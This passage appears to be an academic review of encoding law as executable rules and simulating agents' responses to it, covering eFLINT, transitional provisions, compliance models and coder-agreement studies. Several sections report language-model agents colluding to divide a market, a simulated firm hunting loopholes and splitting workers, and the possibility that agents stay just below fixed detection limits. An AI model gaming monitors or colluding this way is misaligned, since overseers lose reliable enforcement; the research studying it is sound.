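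Another reply is that such terms are less common than critics suppose. A contribution to the *Law School Policy Review*'s blog symposium on "Rules as Code" (2025) argues that much legislation already consists of detailed "if, then" provisions, and that this detail makes it hard to follow. That may be true of tax or benefits law. But Article 541 also has an "if, then" structure, and its single sentence depends on "reasonable" and "minor", so an encoder can get the whole structure right and still have to leave open what those words cover.

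### What happens when a fact is missing?

Suppose the second period ends for the scratched computer and nobody has recorded whether the breach is minor. A closed-world assumption treats any fact that is not recorded or derivable as false, while an open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

The closed-world assumption, which treats unrecorded facts as false, always favours one side, depending on how the rule uses the fact. "Minor breach" is an exception to the buyer's power to cancel, so the buyer can cancel if nobody has recorded that the breach was minor. This happens to match the seller's burden of proof. "Undue delay" is a condition for the bank's breach, so if nobody has recorded it, the bank is never in breach, and a simulation could miss every late correction.

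eFLINT types are closed unless the programmer declares them open. A fact of an open type can be true, false or unknown. If a rule needs an unknown fact, the interpreter stops and reports which one is missing. The surrounding application, or a person using it, then supplies the answer, and the program continues. This answer takes priority over anything that the program has created or derived, but it applies only to the step that needed it. The program can also return a fact to "unknown" with the keyword "Obfuscates", which is different from making it false.

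Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest making a type open if the encoded rules do not change its facts. The type for minor breaches qualifies because no act in article 541 makes a breach minor, but the type for permits such as Ana's does not, because the permit scheme creates and ends permits. Someone adapting the rules to a particular setting can later close an open type by adding a rule that determines its facts, such as a trade association's list of defects that count as minor.

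Open types make missing information visible, but they slow a simulation down because every unknown fact interrupts the run until something supplies a value. The faster, Clingo-based interpreter doesn't support open types yet, so a modeller who uses it has to set the value of every such fact in advance or accept that missing ones count as false.

### When default reasoning gives no answer, or several

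Computer scientists call the closed-world treatment of missing facts "reasoning by default" or "negation as failure". It causes problems when a fact depends on its own absence, either directly or through other rules.

A law might grant 200 euros a month to people with an income below 1,000 euros and count the benefit itself as income. Ana earns 900 euros. There is no consistent answer to whether she qualifies, because the benefit would raise her income to 1,100 euros and disqualify her, but without it her income is 900 euros and she qualifies.

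Other rules have too many answers. Under article 533 of the Japanese Civil Code, each party to a contract such as a sale may refuse to perform until the other offers performance, provided that the other's obligation is due. An encoder might try to express this with two rules:

- The seller is in breach if delivery is due, the goods have not arrived and the buyer is not in breach.
- The buyer is in breach if payment is due, the money has not arrived and the seller is not in breach.

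If neither party does anything on the due date, the rules have two consistent outcomes: either only the seller is in breach, or only the buyer is. Neither matches the article, which allows both to withhold performance. The encoder can fix this by putting the seller in breach only once the buyer has offered payment, and the buyer in breach only once the seller has offered delivery. The only consistent outcome is then that neither is in breach.

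Interpreters deal with these problems in different ways:

| Method | No consistent answer | Several consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| eFLINT's original method | Makes facts true where necessary to escape the contradiction | Picks one in a way that users cannot predict |
| Answer set semantics, used by the Clingo-based interpreter | Returns no answer | Returns all of them |
| Well-founded semantics | Returns one answer, with the affected facts marked unknown | Returns one answer, with the affected facts marked unknown |

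Van Binsbergen and colleagues say the original method was good enough for years of experiments because most encodings had no such cycles and programmers could usually rewrite those that did. In a simulation, though, the method could decide thousands of disputes in favour of sellers for no legal reason, and the output would look normal. Answer set semantics reveals the problem, but the simulation can't continue until someone corrects the rules or chooses an outcome. In separate work, van Binsbergen and colleagues are exploring the well-founded semantics, which would keep the unaffected facts usable. In the sale above, the program could still work out what each party owed.

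Writing a rule as an act can also remove a cycle, because an act's effects depend on the state before it. If an official decides on Ana's benefit each month using the previous month's income, every decision has one answer. She gets the benefit in January, loses it in February because the January benefit counts as income, and gets it back in March. The program now runs without an error, but this on-and-off pattern is evidence of a fault in the benefit rule, which can be corrected only by deciding not to count the benefit as income.

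### Which version of the law applies?

The reform of article 541 raises a further problem because both versions of the article are still in use. The Japanese parliament enacted the reform in May 2017, and it came into force on 1 April 2020, as the Ministry of Justice had announced in a 2019 pamphlet on the new contract rules. A norm is in force if it belongs to the current legal system. Bae distinguishes this from being applicable, which means that courts and officials must use the norm to decide a particular case. A norm no longer in force can still be applicable to facts from when it was in force, which legal theorists call ultractivity.

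A transitional provision specifies how far old rules still apply after a law changes. Under the Japanese reform, the old Code generally governs contracts made before 1 April 2020. Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) gives the example of a two-year lease that began in April 2019. If the parties argue about the deposit when the lease ends in March 2021, the old Code applies, although the new one has been in force for almost a year.

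The date of a contract can determine whether a party may cancel it. Before the reform, scholars traditionally held that a party could cancel only if the other side was at fault for the breach. The reform dropped this requirement. The Ministry of Justice illustrates the old problem with a buyer of computers whose supplier loses its factory in a fire caused by lightning. The buyer wants to cancel and order from someone else but cannot, because the supplier is not at fault. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, confirmed during the COVID-19 pandemic that a party to a contract dated 1 April 2020 or later can cancel even if force majeure caused the default.

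Suppose two buyers order computers from this supplier, one on 20 March 2020 and the other on 20 April, and lightning destroys the factory in May.

| In June 2020 | Contract of 20 March | Contract of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the Code in force | New | New |
| Version that applies | Old | New |
| Can the buyer cancel? | No, on the traditional view | Yes |

An encoding that tracks only the version in force would let both buyers cancel. This mistake is easy to make in eFLINT, because a later declaration of an act replaces an earlier one with the same name. If a programmer updates the rules on 1 April by redeclaring the act of cancelling, the new conditions will apply to every contract in the system. The encoder should keep both versions, store the date of each contract as a fact, and make that date a condition of each version. The old version also needs the exception for minor breaches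 that the courts had already developed.

The date of signing doesn't always determine which version of the Code applies. According to MLIT, if the parties renew a lease by agreement after the reform, the new Code applies from then on, because they can expect it to. A relative's guarantee of the original lease stays under the old Code unless the parties renew the guarantee too. Renewing the lease therefore needs a postcondition that changes the applicable version for the lease but not for the guarantee.

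The enactment date doesn't affect the two computer contracts, but it may affect how simulated agents behave. Japanese businesses had almost three years' notice of the reform, so a supplier who preferred the old rules could have signed long contracts in March 2020. A simulation can show this only if its agents learn about the new law before it comes into force.

Some transitional provisions use a current norm to treat people or companies as if they still had their old status, rather than keeping the old norm applicable. For example, a Korean decree let certain companies remain "small or medium" until March 2018 after the size limits had changed. An encoder can add a new rule that grants the old status to anyone who held it on the day of the change and ends it on the date in the decree. The encoder then doesn't need to preserve the whole old rule.

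The opposite error is to apply a rule too soon. In the United States, the tax authority publishes many of the amounts for a tax year in the autumn before that year begins. A program that takes the latest document available in December will therefore use next year's figures for this year's tax. Bae found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns tested.

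An encoder also cannot always tell from the text the period during which a norm applies. Bae describes an old transitional clause in a Korean tax act that the Supreme Court considered still in force after the legislature had amended the entire act. The Constitutional Court later held that reading unconstitutional. An encoder working between the two decisions would have had good authority for keeping the clause, but would have had to remove it after the second decision, although the legislature had not changed the text in the meantime.

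## How do simulated agents respond to the encoded law?

An encoding specifies the legal result of an act, but not whether anyone will perform it. A simulation therefore also needs a model of how agents choose, and it runs the two models in a loop.

### The simulation loop

Suppose Ben lives in Ana's parking zone and has no permit. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

1. Ben looks at his options and parks without a permit.
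2. The norm engine, which is the program that runs the encoded rules, adds a violation to the normative state.
3. If an inspector notices, a sanction rule gives Ben a duty to pay a fine.
4. Ben now has less money and a stronger impression that inspectors are about. In the next round he may apply for a permit, which he could have done all along.

The law simulator that Cristani and colleagues plan has this structure, with two kinds of feedback to the agents. Changing the rules can alter people's inclinations, since fewer may be willing to do something once it is forbidden. Applying the rules can also alter an individual's legal position, for example when a punishment takes away a permission. The norm engine can compute the change in legal position from the encoding, but the modeller has to assume how inclinations change.

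The modeller doesn't need the whole loop to play out a single case. In the jewellery case, the modeller already knew what the buyer and seller had done and wanted only the legal result. The same method could be used on a population, for example by applying a draft tax rule to thousands of invented tax returns and counting how many people would pay more. Van Binsbergen and colleagues think eFLINT should be able to support this kind of study, but had not yet demonstrated it in their 2026 paper. Such a study would still hold behaviour fixed, so if the tax leads some people to work less or hide income, the modeller needs agents that respond to it.

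### A formula for breaking the law

Cristani and colleagues make the response depend on what a person expects to gain. Let k be the expected benefit of violating a norm minus the expected benefit of complying with it. The probability that the person violates the norm is

P = 0 if k ≤ 0

P = 1 − exp(−αk) if k > 0

The parameter α measures an agent's tendency to break the law. A "legalist" has α = 0 and never breaks the law, however large the gain. An "opportunist" has an infinite α and breaks the law whenever there is a gain. Every other agent is "neutral", with an α in between, and becomes more likely to break the law as the gain rises.

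This example is only an illustration, because the published model leaves the chance of being caught to a later paper. Suppose parking without a permit saves Ben 10 euros, the fine is 30 euros, and his α is 0.1. If inspectors catch him with probability p, then k = 10 − 30p.

| Chance of being caught | k | Ben (neutral, α = 0.1) | An opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 7 | 50% | 100% |
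| 20% | 4 | 33% | 100% |
| 30% | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| One in three or more | 0 or less | 0% | 0% |

When the chance of being caught reaches one in three, the expected fine equals the saving, so nobody has a reason to break the rule. Neutral agents stop breaking it gradually as the chance rises toward this point, while opportunists all stop at once. Real populations would respond less abruptly because people save different amounts by breaking a rule and misjudge their chances of being caught. The formula uses the chance Ben believes he faces, which may be far from the true one.

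The value of α also depends on the unit of measurement. If the modeller switches from euros to cents, k is multiplied by 100, so α must be divided by 100 to give the same result. An α of 0.1 therefore can't describe Ben's character until the modeller has chosen the unit.

The formula also preserves the difference between a fine and a charge. Ben pays a toll whenever the road saves him more than the toll costs, but he sometimes obeys the speed limit even when speeding would save him more than the expected fine, and α determines how often.

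The rest of the design is a simple artificial society that advances one year at a time. Everyone lives for exactly 80 years. Each year, 5% of single adults marry and 5% of married adults divorce. Cristani and colleagues chose figures like these arbitrarily and intend users to replace them with real statistics. Attitudes to the law also change at fixed yearly rates. 10% of legalists and 10% of opportunists become neutral, while 5% of neutral people become legalists and another 5% become opportunists.

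Without births or migration, these attitude figures would move any starting population towards a quarter legalists, half neutral people and a quarter opportunists, regardless of the law. If all the neutral people were like Ben, about 30% of this population would park illegally when the chance of being caught was 30%, and nobody would when it was one in three. Most of the offenders at 30% would be opportunists, so the result depends heavily on an invented number.

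The work is a theoretical model with no reported simulation results. The researchers plan to connect GAMA, an agent simulation platform, to Houdini, a program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic. Handling detection would require the logic to apply rules with a certain probability, which they describe as non-trivial.

### Different attitudes to compliance

An agent's tendency to break the law can also affect how it plans a whole series of acts. In *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Glaze and Inclezan (2025) give a simulated agent one of three behaviour modes, which a human controller can change during the run. Their software translates the norms from a policy language into answer set programming, so that a solver can search for the best plan.

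In one example, a robot collects gold, silver and iron from a grid of nine locations. A norm requires it to collect them in that order. In Safe mode the robot obeys this norm and enters only low-risk locations. In Normal mode it obeys the norm and avoids only high-risk ones. In Risky mode it ignores both the norm and the danger, though it doesn't break rules for the sake of it. In one scenario the Safe plan has 14 steps, the Normal plan 12 and the Risky plan 7.

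Obeying the norm accounts for only three of the seven extra steps that Safe takes compared with Risky. A robot that collected the ores in the right order but ignored danger would need ten steps, three more than Risky. The other four come from avoiding dangerous locations. A modeller who wants to measure the burden of a law therefore has to vary compliance separately from other kinds of caution.

In another scenario, the silver is in a medium-risk location. The Safe robot collects the gold and then waits indefinitely unless the controller changes its mode. This could show a policy maker that the rules leave a fully compliant agent unable to finish its task. When the mode changes, the software evaluates each past act under the mode in force at the time, much as new laws usually don't apply to old acts. The prototype handles one agent, and Glaze and Inclezan leave simulations with several interacting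 agents to future work.

People also break rules for good reasons, as when a train driver enters a forbidden tunnel to rescue passengers. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) design agents for such cases using large language models, the type of AI behind modern chatbots. The agents live in a simulated town with traffic lights. Each rates its situation from 1 to 100 on five points: the risk of being caught, the benefit of a violation, what others are doing, what others would approve of, and how legitimate a violation would be. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative exists.

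Each agent also has a threshold based on its personality, with higher values for cautious characters. If the agent rates the legitimacy of breaking the rule below this threshold, it must comply, even if a violation would be profitable and safe. In one example, an agent rates legitimacy at 78 during a fire and crosses against a red light. The next day, with no fire, it rates legitimacy at 18 at the same crossing and waits. Human evaluators found these agents more plausible than agents without the added design. When Yehia and colleagues removed the legitimacy test, the earlier failures returned.

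This design would suit a study of emergencies but not one of ordinary lawbreaking. Most people who park illegally do so for convenience, and the legitimacy test is meant to prevent such violations. Cristani and colleagues' formula has the opposite limitation. It explains a violation only by the violator's gain, so no agent will break a rule to save someone else unless the modeller counts that person's safety as part of the gain.

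Both designs also assume that punishment discourages people. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe cases where it may not. They distinguish four types of intentional violation, each of which calls for a different response:

| Type | Example | Does the violator want to be seen? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No | Sanction |
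| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | It makes no difference | No sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned health images to get the ban changed | Yes | Sanction, but record the protest as a possible reason for reform |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Yes | Sanction, and disregard it when considering reform |

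Stricter monitoring should reduce direct violations, but it could encourage activists and trolls by giving them more publicity. A formula based on gain can represent this effect only if the modeller counts publicity as a benefit. Slavkovik and colleagues derived the classification by analysing examples and did not test it in a simulation.

### How the agents know the law

So far the agents have known the rules perfectly. A normative advisor, an agent that reasons about the norms for others, can give them that knowledge. Van Binsbergen and colleagues report experiments in eFLINT with a single advisor that monitors all the agents and with a separate advisor for each agent.

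An agent with its own advisor can test an act before performing it. For example, a simulated bank that has a duty to correct Ana's address could query its advisor about falsely confirming that the address is right. The advisor tries the false confirmation on a copy of the current state and reports the result. If it would end the duty but count as one violation, the bank has to decide whether to commit that violation, so better legal advice doesn't necessarily lead to better compliance.

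Separate advisors can also disagree. If the seller's advisor treats a scratch on a computer as a minor breach and the buyer's advisor does not, each side will act on its own view of whether the contract still exists. This lets a modeller simulate a legal dispute, though another agent has to act as the court. In other experiments by the same research group, some agents decided how to respond to violations, sometimes with help from a person.

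Sileno, Boer and Van Engers put the legal rules inside each agent in *The institutional stance in agent-based simulations*. They argue that legal experts find it more natural to picture a person who carries a version of the law in their head. The agent's internal rules produce four kinds of instruction: you can, you cannot, you must, and you do not have to. Because every agent has its own copy of the rules, a modeller can give one agent a mistaken version. For example, a buyer might believe that any late delivery allows immediate cancellation. The modeller still needs a correct version outside the agents to detect the mistake.

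The agents' roles come from stories about people who obey or break rules. As Sileno and colleagues point out, the law of sale requires the buyer to pay and the seller to deliver, but does not specify what either will do if the other doesn't. The modeller therefore writes down typical patterns of behaviour, including non-compliance, and gives each role its own beliefs, goals and plans. An agent then chooses among these plans.

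An agent can take one of two attitudes toward each set of rules. An agent with a "deontic" attitude treats a norm as a reason in itself and drops any plan that would break it. A "consequentialist" agent keeps such plans and weighs their results. The same person could be deontic about family obligations and consequentialist about parking. The preliminary software includes only the deontic attitude, with two examples, a sale and the myth of Achilles trying to avoid the Trojan War.

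Stories can suggest ways of breaking a law that no formula would produce. But they don't show how common each role is, so a modeller who builds a population of agents from them has to find that out separately.

### *Law in Silico*

Language models can also generate agents' behaviour, since they have learned from a vast amount of writing about how people act. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used them to simulate citizens and, in some experiments, judges and legislators.

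The population study used 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries. Each agent had a profile that included details such as age, income, education, religion and drug use, drawn from national statistics. Each agent faced one scene, such as an opportunity to shoplift from a luxury store or to attack someone with a bottle in a bar, and chose between two legal options and one illegal option. The study compared the share of agents who chose the illegal option with the recorded crime rate per head.

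| Crime and country | Recorded rate | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, country A (developed) | 1.35% | 1.03% | 1.16% |
| Theft, country B (developed) | 1.57% | 1.59% | 1.79% |
| Theft, country C (developing) | 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| Theft, country D (developing) | 0.04% | 2.41% | 0.28% |
| Assault, country A | 0.26% | 11.99% | 0.25% |
| Assault, country B | 0.17% | 7.13% | 0.22% |
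| Assault, country C | 0.01% | 36.24% | 0.01% |
| Assault, country D | 0.03% | 41.00% | 2.17% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated rates largely reflect the real ones, and Qwen's figures for countries A, B and C are close. The researchers attribute the high figures for developing countries partly to unreported crime. That could explain some of the gap, but not why 36% of country C's citizens attacked someone under one model and only 0.01%, or one agent in 10,000, did under the other. Both simulations based their agents on the same statistics, so the difference comes from the language models.

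The comparison also sets a recorded crime rate for a whole population, most of whom never get into a bar fight, against a rate for simulated agents who were all in the bar. Making the scene more provocative, or less, would probably have changed the simulated rate without affecting the recorded one. And because the agents in this comparison had no information about the law or its penalties, a close match is little evidence of how they respond to law.

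A separate test, using Qwen and country A, varied the expected punishment from 0 (no consequences) to 5 (extremely severe). Simulated crime rose sharply when agents were told that offenders rarely got into trouble, and fell as the expected punishment increased. At level 3, "serious consequences likely", all three simulated crime rates were zero. The direction is plausible, but real countries with serious penalties still have theft. A sentence about punishment may influence an agent that has just read it far more than the threat of punishment would influence a drunk person in a bar.

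The smaller experiments used the full loop. A company and its three workers each acted twice a month for four simulated months in an isolated town. The company tried to maximise its profit, and the workers a welfare score based on money, hours, wages and safety. They could negotiate, strike, sue or damage property. A language model called the Game Master determined the result of each action. Other language-model components judged lawsuits, set penalties, and wrote new laws when cases exposed a gap in the existing ones. Each setting was run six times.

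| Setting | Workers' welfare, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|
| No legal system | 58.75 ± 11.80 |
| No laws at first, but a legislature that can add them | 67.52 ± 7.21 |
| Basic labour laws from the start | 74.72 ± 7.35 |
| Basic labour laws, but suing costs money and counts as absence from work | 69.63 ± 9.46 |

When the legislature closed one loophole, the company looked for another. In the setting without law, it also tried eight times to divide the workers, for example by offering one of them a bonus. After seven of these attempts, fewer than two workers kept protesting. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and a modeller writing a fixed list of acts might not have thought of it.

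The numerical results are weaker evidence. The five-point difference between cheap and costly lawsuits is hard to distinguish from chance, because each setting had only six runs and the difference is smaller than either standard deviation. In another setting, a corrupt system reversed 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured workers. The workers became worse off, which follows almost directly from the design. The change in behaviour is more informative. Workers filed about 3.7 lawsuits per run instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8, so both had adjusted to a court that favoured the company.

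### Statutes as text and statutes as rules

In *Law in Silico*, the judge reads the law as text, so it can deal with acts nobody foresaw, such as the divisive bonus, and apply vague terms without a fixed threshold. But the judge may rule the same act lawful in one run and unlawful in the next. If workers do better after an amendment, the modeller can't easily tell whether the company changed its behaviour or the judge interpreted the law differently. An executed encoding gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, but it covers only the acts the encoder included.

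*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that combined language-model agents with executed rules. It simulated two firms that each decide how much of two products to make. A product's price falls as their total output of it rises. The firms can earn more by dividing the market so that each specialises in one product, which competition law would treat as collusion if they agreed to it. The experiment compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each, and scored each run for collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

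| | No rule | Written ban in the agents' instructions | Executed rules with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean score when both firms used GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |

The executed rules form a small transition system in which a firm is active, under warning, fined or suspended. A public file lists every permitted move between these states. After each round, one program checks the published market data for signs of collusion, and another applies the sanction specified in the file. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and can rise to 100%. The agents also receive a notice of their current status each round.

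According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, sanctions deter collusion when pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from it, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Ben's parking decision follows the same rule, since a one-in-three chance of a 30-euro fine cancels out a saving of 10 euros. However, the firms did not just calculate this and comply from the start. Across the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 runs had at least one sanction or warning.

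Nobody enforced the written ban, so the experiment mainly compares a rule without consequences to one with them. The large difference between the written ban and the executed rules therefore doesn't show that code works better than text. A fairer test would have a language-model judge enforce the written ban using the same evidence and fines. The detection program also looked for concentration and specialisation, which make up the collusion score. A firm that learned to stay just below the limits would avoid fines and improve its score, even if it still colluded in some other way. The researchers acknowledge that agents could exploit the fixed limits.

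This setting also avoids the hardest part of combining the two approaches, which is deciding which legal category an act falls under. The firms submitted their decisions as numbers, so no program had to classify them. If a simulated employer wrote, "I'll give you a bonus if you stop striking", something would have to translate that sentence into an encoded act for the norm engine. A language model could do this, and the modeller could then check its translations separately from the legal reasoning.

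Rules that seem incidental can change the outcome even when the agents and their goals stay the same. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) put language-model agents in a simple market with four buyers and four sellers and changed only the trading procedure. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade they achieved under three of the five procedures.

| Procedure | Average of four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
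|---|---|---|---|
| A program collects sealed bids and matches them | 88.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Traders arrive one at a time and post or accept offers | 71.5% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

A statute on sales usually doesn't specify how buyers and sellers find each other, but a simulation has to. Two modellers could encode the same statute correctly, choose different trading procedures, and reach different conclusions about whether the law helps trade. Changing the language model could also reverse the result, since Claude did much better when traders arrived one at a time and Gemini did much better in random pairs. Chupilkin warns against treating these results as stable facts about human markets or about language models in general.

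### Testing simulated behaviour against real behaviour

Simulated agents need to be realistic if the simulation is used to predict what people will do, but not if it is used to find out what the encoding permits. Suppose a selfish simulated buyer cancels without first demanding delivery because an encoding of article 541 allows it. The modeller can confirm that the encoding allows this by reading the trace, whether or not real buyers are selfish. A claim that 12% of buyers would cancel this way needs evidence about people.

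*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) observes that most simulations of behaviour with language models have not been adjusted to fit real-world data. Their creators usually check whether the behaviour looks plausible or resembles the results of controlled experiments. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses a more demanding test for security and privacy attitudes, comparing simulated users with patterns that earlier research had established in people.

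Bisbee and colleagues (2024), cited in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), found that language models' survey answers could match human averages but varied too little. The answers also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt, and the relationships between variables differed from those in human surveys. The lack of variation is a particular problem for simulating law because the people who break a rule are often unusual. If every agent resembles the average citizen, and the average citizen complies, the simulation will show no crime.

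A stronger test is whether the agents predict how behaviour changes when the law does. For the reform of article 541, a modeller could fit the agents to disputes over contracts made before April 2020, switch to the new rules, and compare the simulated cancellations with the real ones that followed. The agents' predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast that nothing will change. If the agents use language models, the training data may already describe the reform and its effects. A fairer test would use a reform that took effect after the model's training ended, and record the prediction before the results were known.

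## Do different encoders turn the same law into the same rules?

Even with realistic agents, a simulation can mislead because the encoded rules depend on who wrote them. If two people encode the same section of a law and their rules give different results for the same case, one simulation may show that a reform works and the other that it fails. Researchers have studied how closely encoders agree, first with people and more recently with language models.

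### Three coders and the Copyright Act

For *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 in late 2020. They used Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. A Turnip coder first defines "atoms", mostly named statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into if-then rules. Each assistant had up to 7.5 hours a week for two weeks.

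In the first week, the coders worked without contact on four exceptions that allow "fair dealing" with a protected work: for research or study, for criticism or review, for parody or satire, and for reporting news. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and drafted a shared list of atoms. They then worked alone again on three other sections, which cover what copyright consists of, which works have it, and what infringes it.

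A program compared the coders' files in pairs by matching the text of their atoms and rules:

similarity = items that both coders have ÷ average number of items per coder

If one coder defines 20 atoms, another defines 30, and 10 are the same, the similarity is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%. The researchers recalculated the similarity after making the naming style uniform, dropping words such as "the", putting verbs in the present tense and, where they could, repairing rules that would not run.

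| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% concerns only vocabulary. The coders started the second week with a common list of atoms, so a large rise was almost guaranteed. The outcome of a case depends on the rules, and fewer than two in five rules matched even after tidying. Much of the first week's disagreement was also trivial, since tidying alone raised the similarity of atoms from 4% to 40%.

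Comparing the text of two encodings is a poor way to test whether they express the same law, though. A coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two, and the program counts these as different even though they give the same result in every case. Section 31(1)(c) gives copyright owners a right over commercial rental of certain recorded works, but not of computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" as a condition. Another wrote a general rule, an exception and a ranking between them. Witt and colleagues regard both as technically sound, but under the usual proof rules of this logic they can differ when nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program. The single rule then doesn't apply, because its condition must be proved, while the general rule still does, because nothing proves the exception.

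The experiment had only three participants, who already knew each other's work. They encoded different provisions each week so that growing familiarity with the text couldn't explain the rise in agreement. But the second week's provisions may have been easier to encode the same way. A stronger design would give the same sections to a larger group and let only half the group meet first.

The meeting left several difficulties of interpretation unsolved:

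| Difficulty | Where it arises in the Act |
|---|---|
| Vague terms | "the ordinary course of a business" |
| Unclear sentence structure | A clause on adaptations refers back to "the first-mentioned work" |
| Open lists | The factors for deciding whether someone authorised an infringement "include" three, so there may be others |
| Links to other provisions and to case law | Courts have interpreted "research or study" |
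| Facts nobody can settle in advance | Whether a news report sufficiently acknowledged its source |

One coder encoded "research or study" in section 40 as a single atom, while another used separate atoms for research and for study. The separate atoms fit the case law better, because an Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. The combined atom can still give the right result, since either purpose is enough for the exception, but it doesn't show which question the court would ask.

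The three coders also differed on section 40(2), which lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a dealing is fair. One coder wrote these as ordinary facts instead of obligations, so in a simulation using that version, an official who ignored all five would break no rule.

### Fourteen coders and seven Italian texts

The group behind the planned law simulator ran a larger experiment, which Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*. They recruited 23 jurists and 7 other people, taught them the basics of defeasible deontic logic in a workshop, and gave them a trial task. In the main experiment, the 14 who had completed the trial task accurately each encoded seven extracts from Italian criminal and private law, between 673 and 2,344 characters long. Participants then exchanged their code and corrected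 it.

Next, the participants encoded short stories about invented cases, and five technical experts ran these against the encoded law with the reasoning program Houdini. Any difference between the program's decision and the coder's own counted as a problem to review.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average coding time | 3.99 seconds per character, or about two hours a page |
| Range | 1.8 to 5.91 seconds per character |
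| Length of the code | 19% longer than the legal text, on average |
| Average error rate on the cases | 6% |

People who rated themselves as experts were slightly faster, but the correlation was weak (−0.29). At this speed, encoding the whole Italian Criminal Code would take about 485 hours. Finding, encoding and testing cases would bring the total to 2,813 hours.

Cristani and colleagues conclude that legal coding is reliable, but the 6% supports a narrower claim. The coders had all passed a test that more than half the recruits did not pass, and they had corrected their code with colleagues' help. The same people also encoded both the law and the cases, and the researchers acknowledge that using different people would probably have produced more errors. A coder who misunderstands the law can make the same mistake in the rules and in the expected answer, and the two will then agree despite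 the error.

Such a check can miss problems like those in one participant's published encoding of Article 575 of the Criminal Code. The article punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, and with life if the killer used poison or planned the killing. The participant's code sets the ordinary sentence at exactly 21 years, so in a simulation of sentencing every ordinary killer would receive the minimum. As printed, the rules also leave the ordinary sentence in place when the life sentence applies, because the code doesn't rank one above the other.

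The study did not measure how similar the participants' rules were, so the only evidence on agreement comes from individual cases. All the participants agreed that a telephone deal for a set of knives was a sale. They disagreed about Mario, who poisoned his brother after years of abuse. In an earlier version of the paper, *Explainability by design* (2025), one participant argues that the abuse amounted to provocation, which reduces the sentence. The participant thought this might cancel out the use of poison but probably not the planning. The dispute concerns qualification, since everyone had the same story and the same article.

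A modeller needs to know whether independent encodings of the same text give the same answers in the same cases, and neither experiment measured this. The Australian experiment measured whether coders wrote the same rules, without checking whether those rules decided cases alike. The Italian one checked decisions but did not compare different coders' rules.

### Following the text or its purpose

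Some differences between encoders come from their choice of method. An encoder can write an isomorphic encoding, whose parts correspond to the parts of the legal text, with a rule for each clause and an exception for each exception. An encoder can also start from what the provision is meant to achieve and write whatever rules produce that result.

Isomorphic code is easier to check and maintain. A lawyer can read the statute and the code side by side, and an amendment to one clause usually means changing one rule. Errors are also easier to locate. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) encodes US tax forms with one function for each computed box. If a test return has the wrong total, comparing the boxes one by one can show where the calculation first went wrong.

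Courts often look beyond a law's wording, which is a reason for encoders not to rely on the wording alone. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that Australian courts read a provision in light of its context and purpose. Literal encoding therefore follows a method of interpretation that the courts regard as outdated. An isomorphic encoding of the old article 541 of the Japanese Civil Code, for example, would have matched the text but let buyers cancel over minor breaches, which the courts did not allow.

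The text also doesn't always have a single structure for encoders to follow. Burdon and colleagues cite an older analysis that found 48 possible interpretations of a two-sentence provision, because it was ambiguous how its parts connected.

Their own project encoded an Australian statute of 2019 that makes firms specify which consumers a financial product is meant for. Three legally trained coders worked with legal academics and a software company, Realta Logic, in four steps:

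1. The coders encoded the text literally and listed every provision that they could not settle that way.
2. The coders and academics looked for help in the rest of the Act and in other material.
3. Realta decided how to encode each ambiguity, based mainly on the regulator's guidance and its experience of what businesses need.
4. The coders wrote the final rules.

One section requires firms to keep certain information about how they distribute a product. The coders could have defined "information" as items A, B and C together and written one duty to record it, but they wrote a separate duty for each item. The two versions can give different results. In the combined version that the paper prints, the duty arises only if all three items exist, so a firm with A and B but no C has to record nothing. With separate duties, it must record A and B. The number of violations can also differ. A firm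 that has all three items and records none breaks one duty in the combined version and three duties when they are separate.

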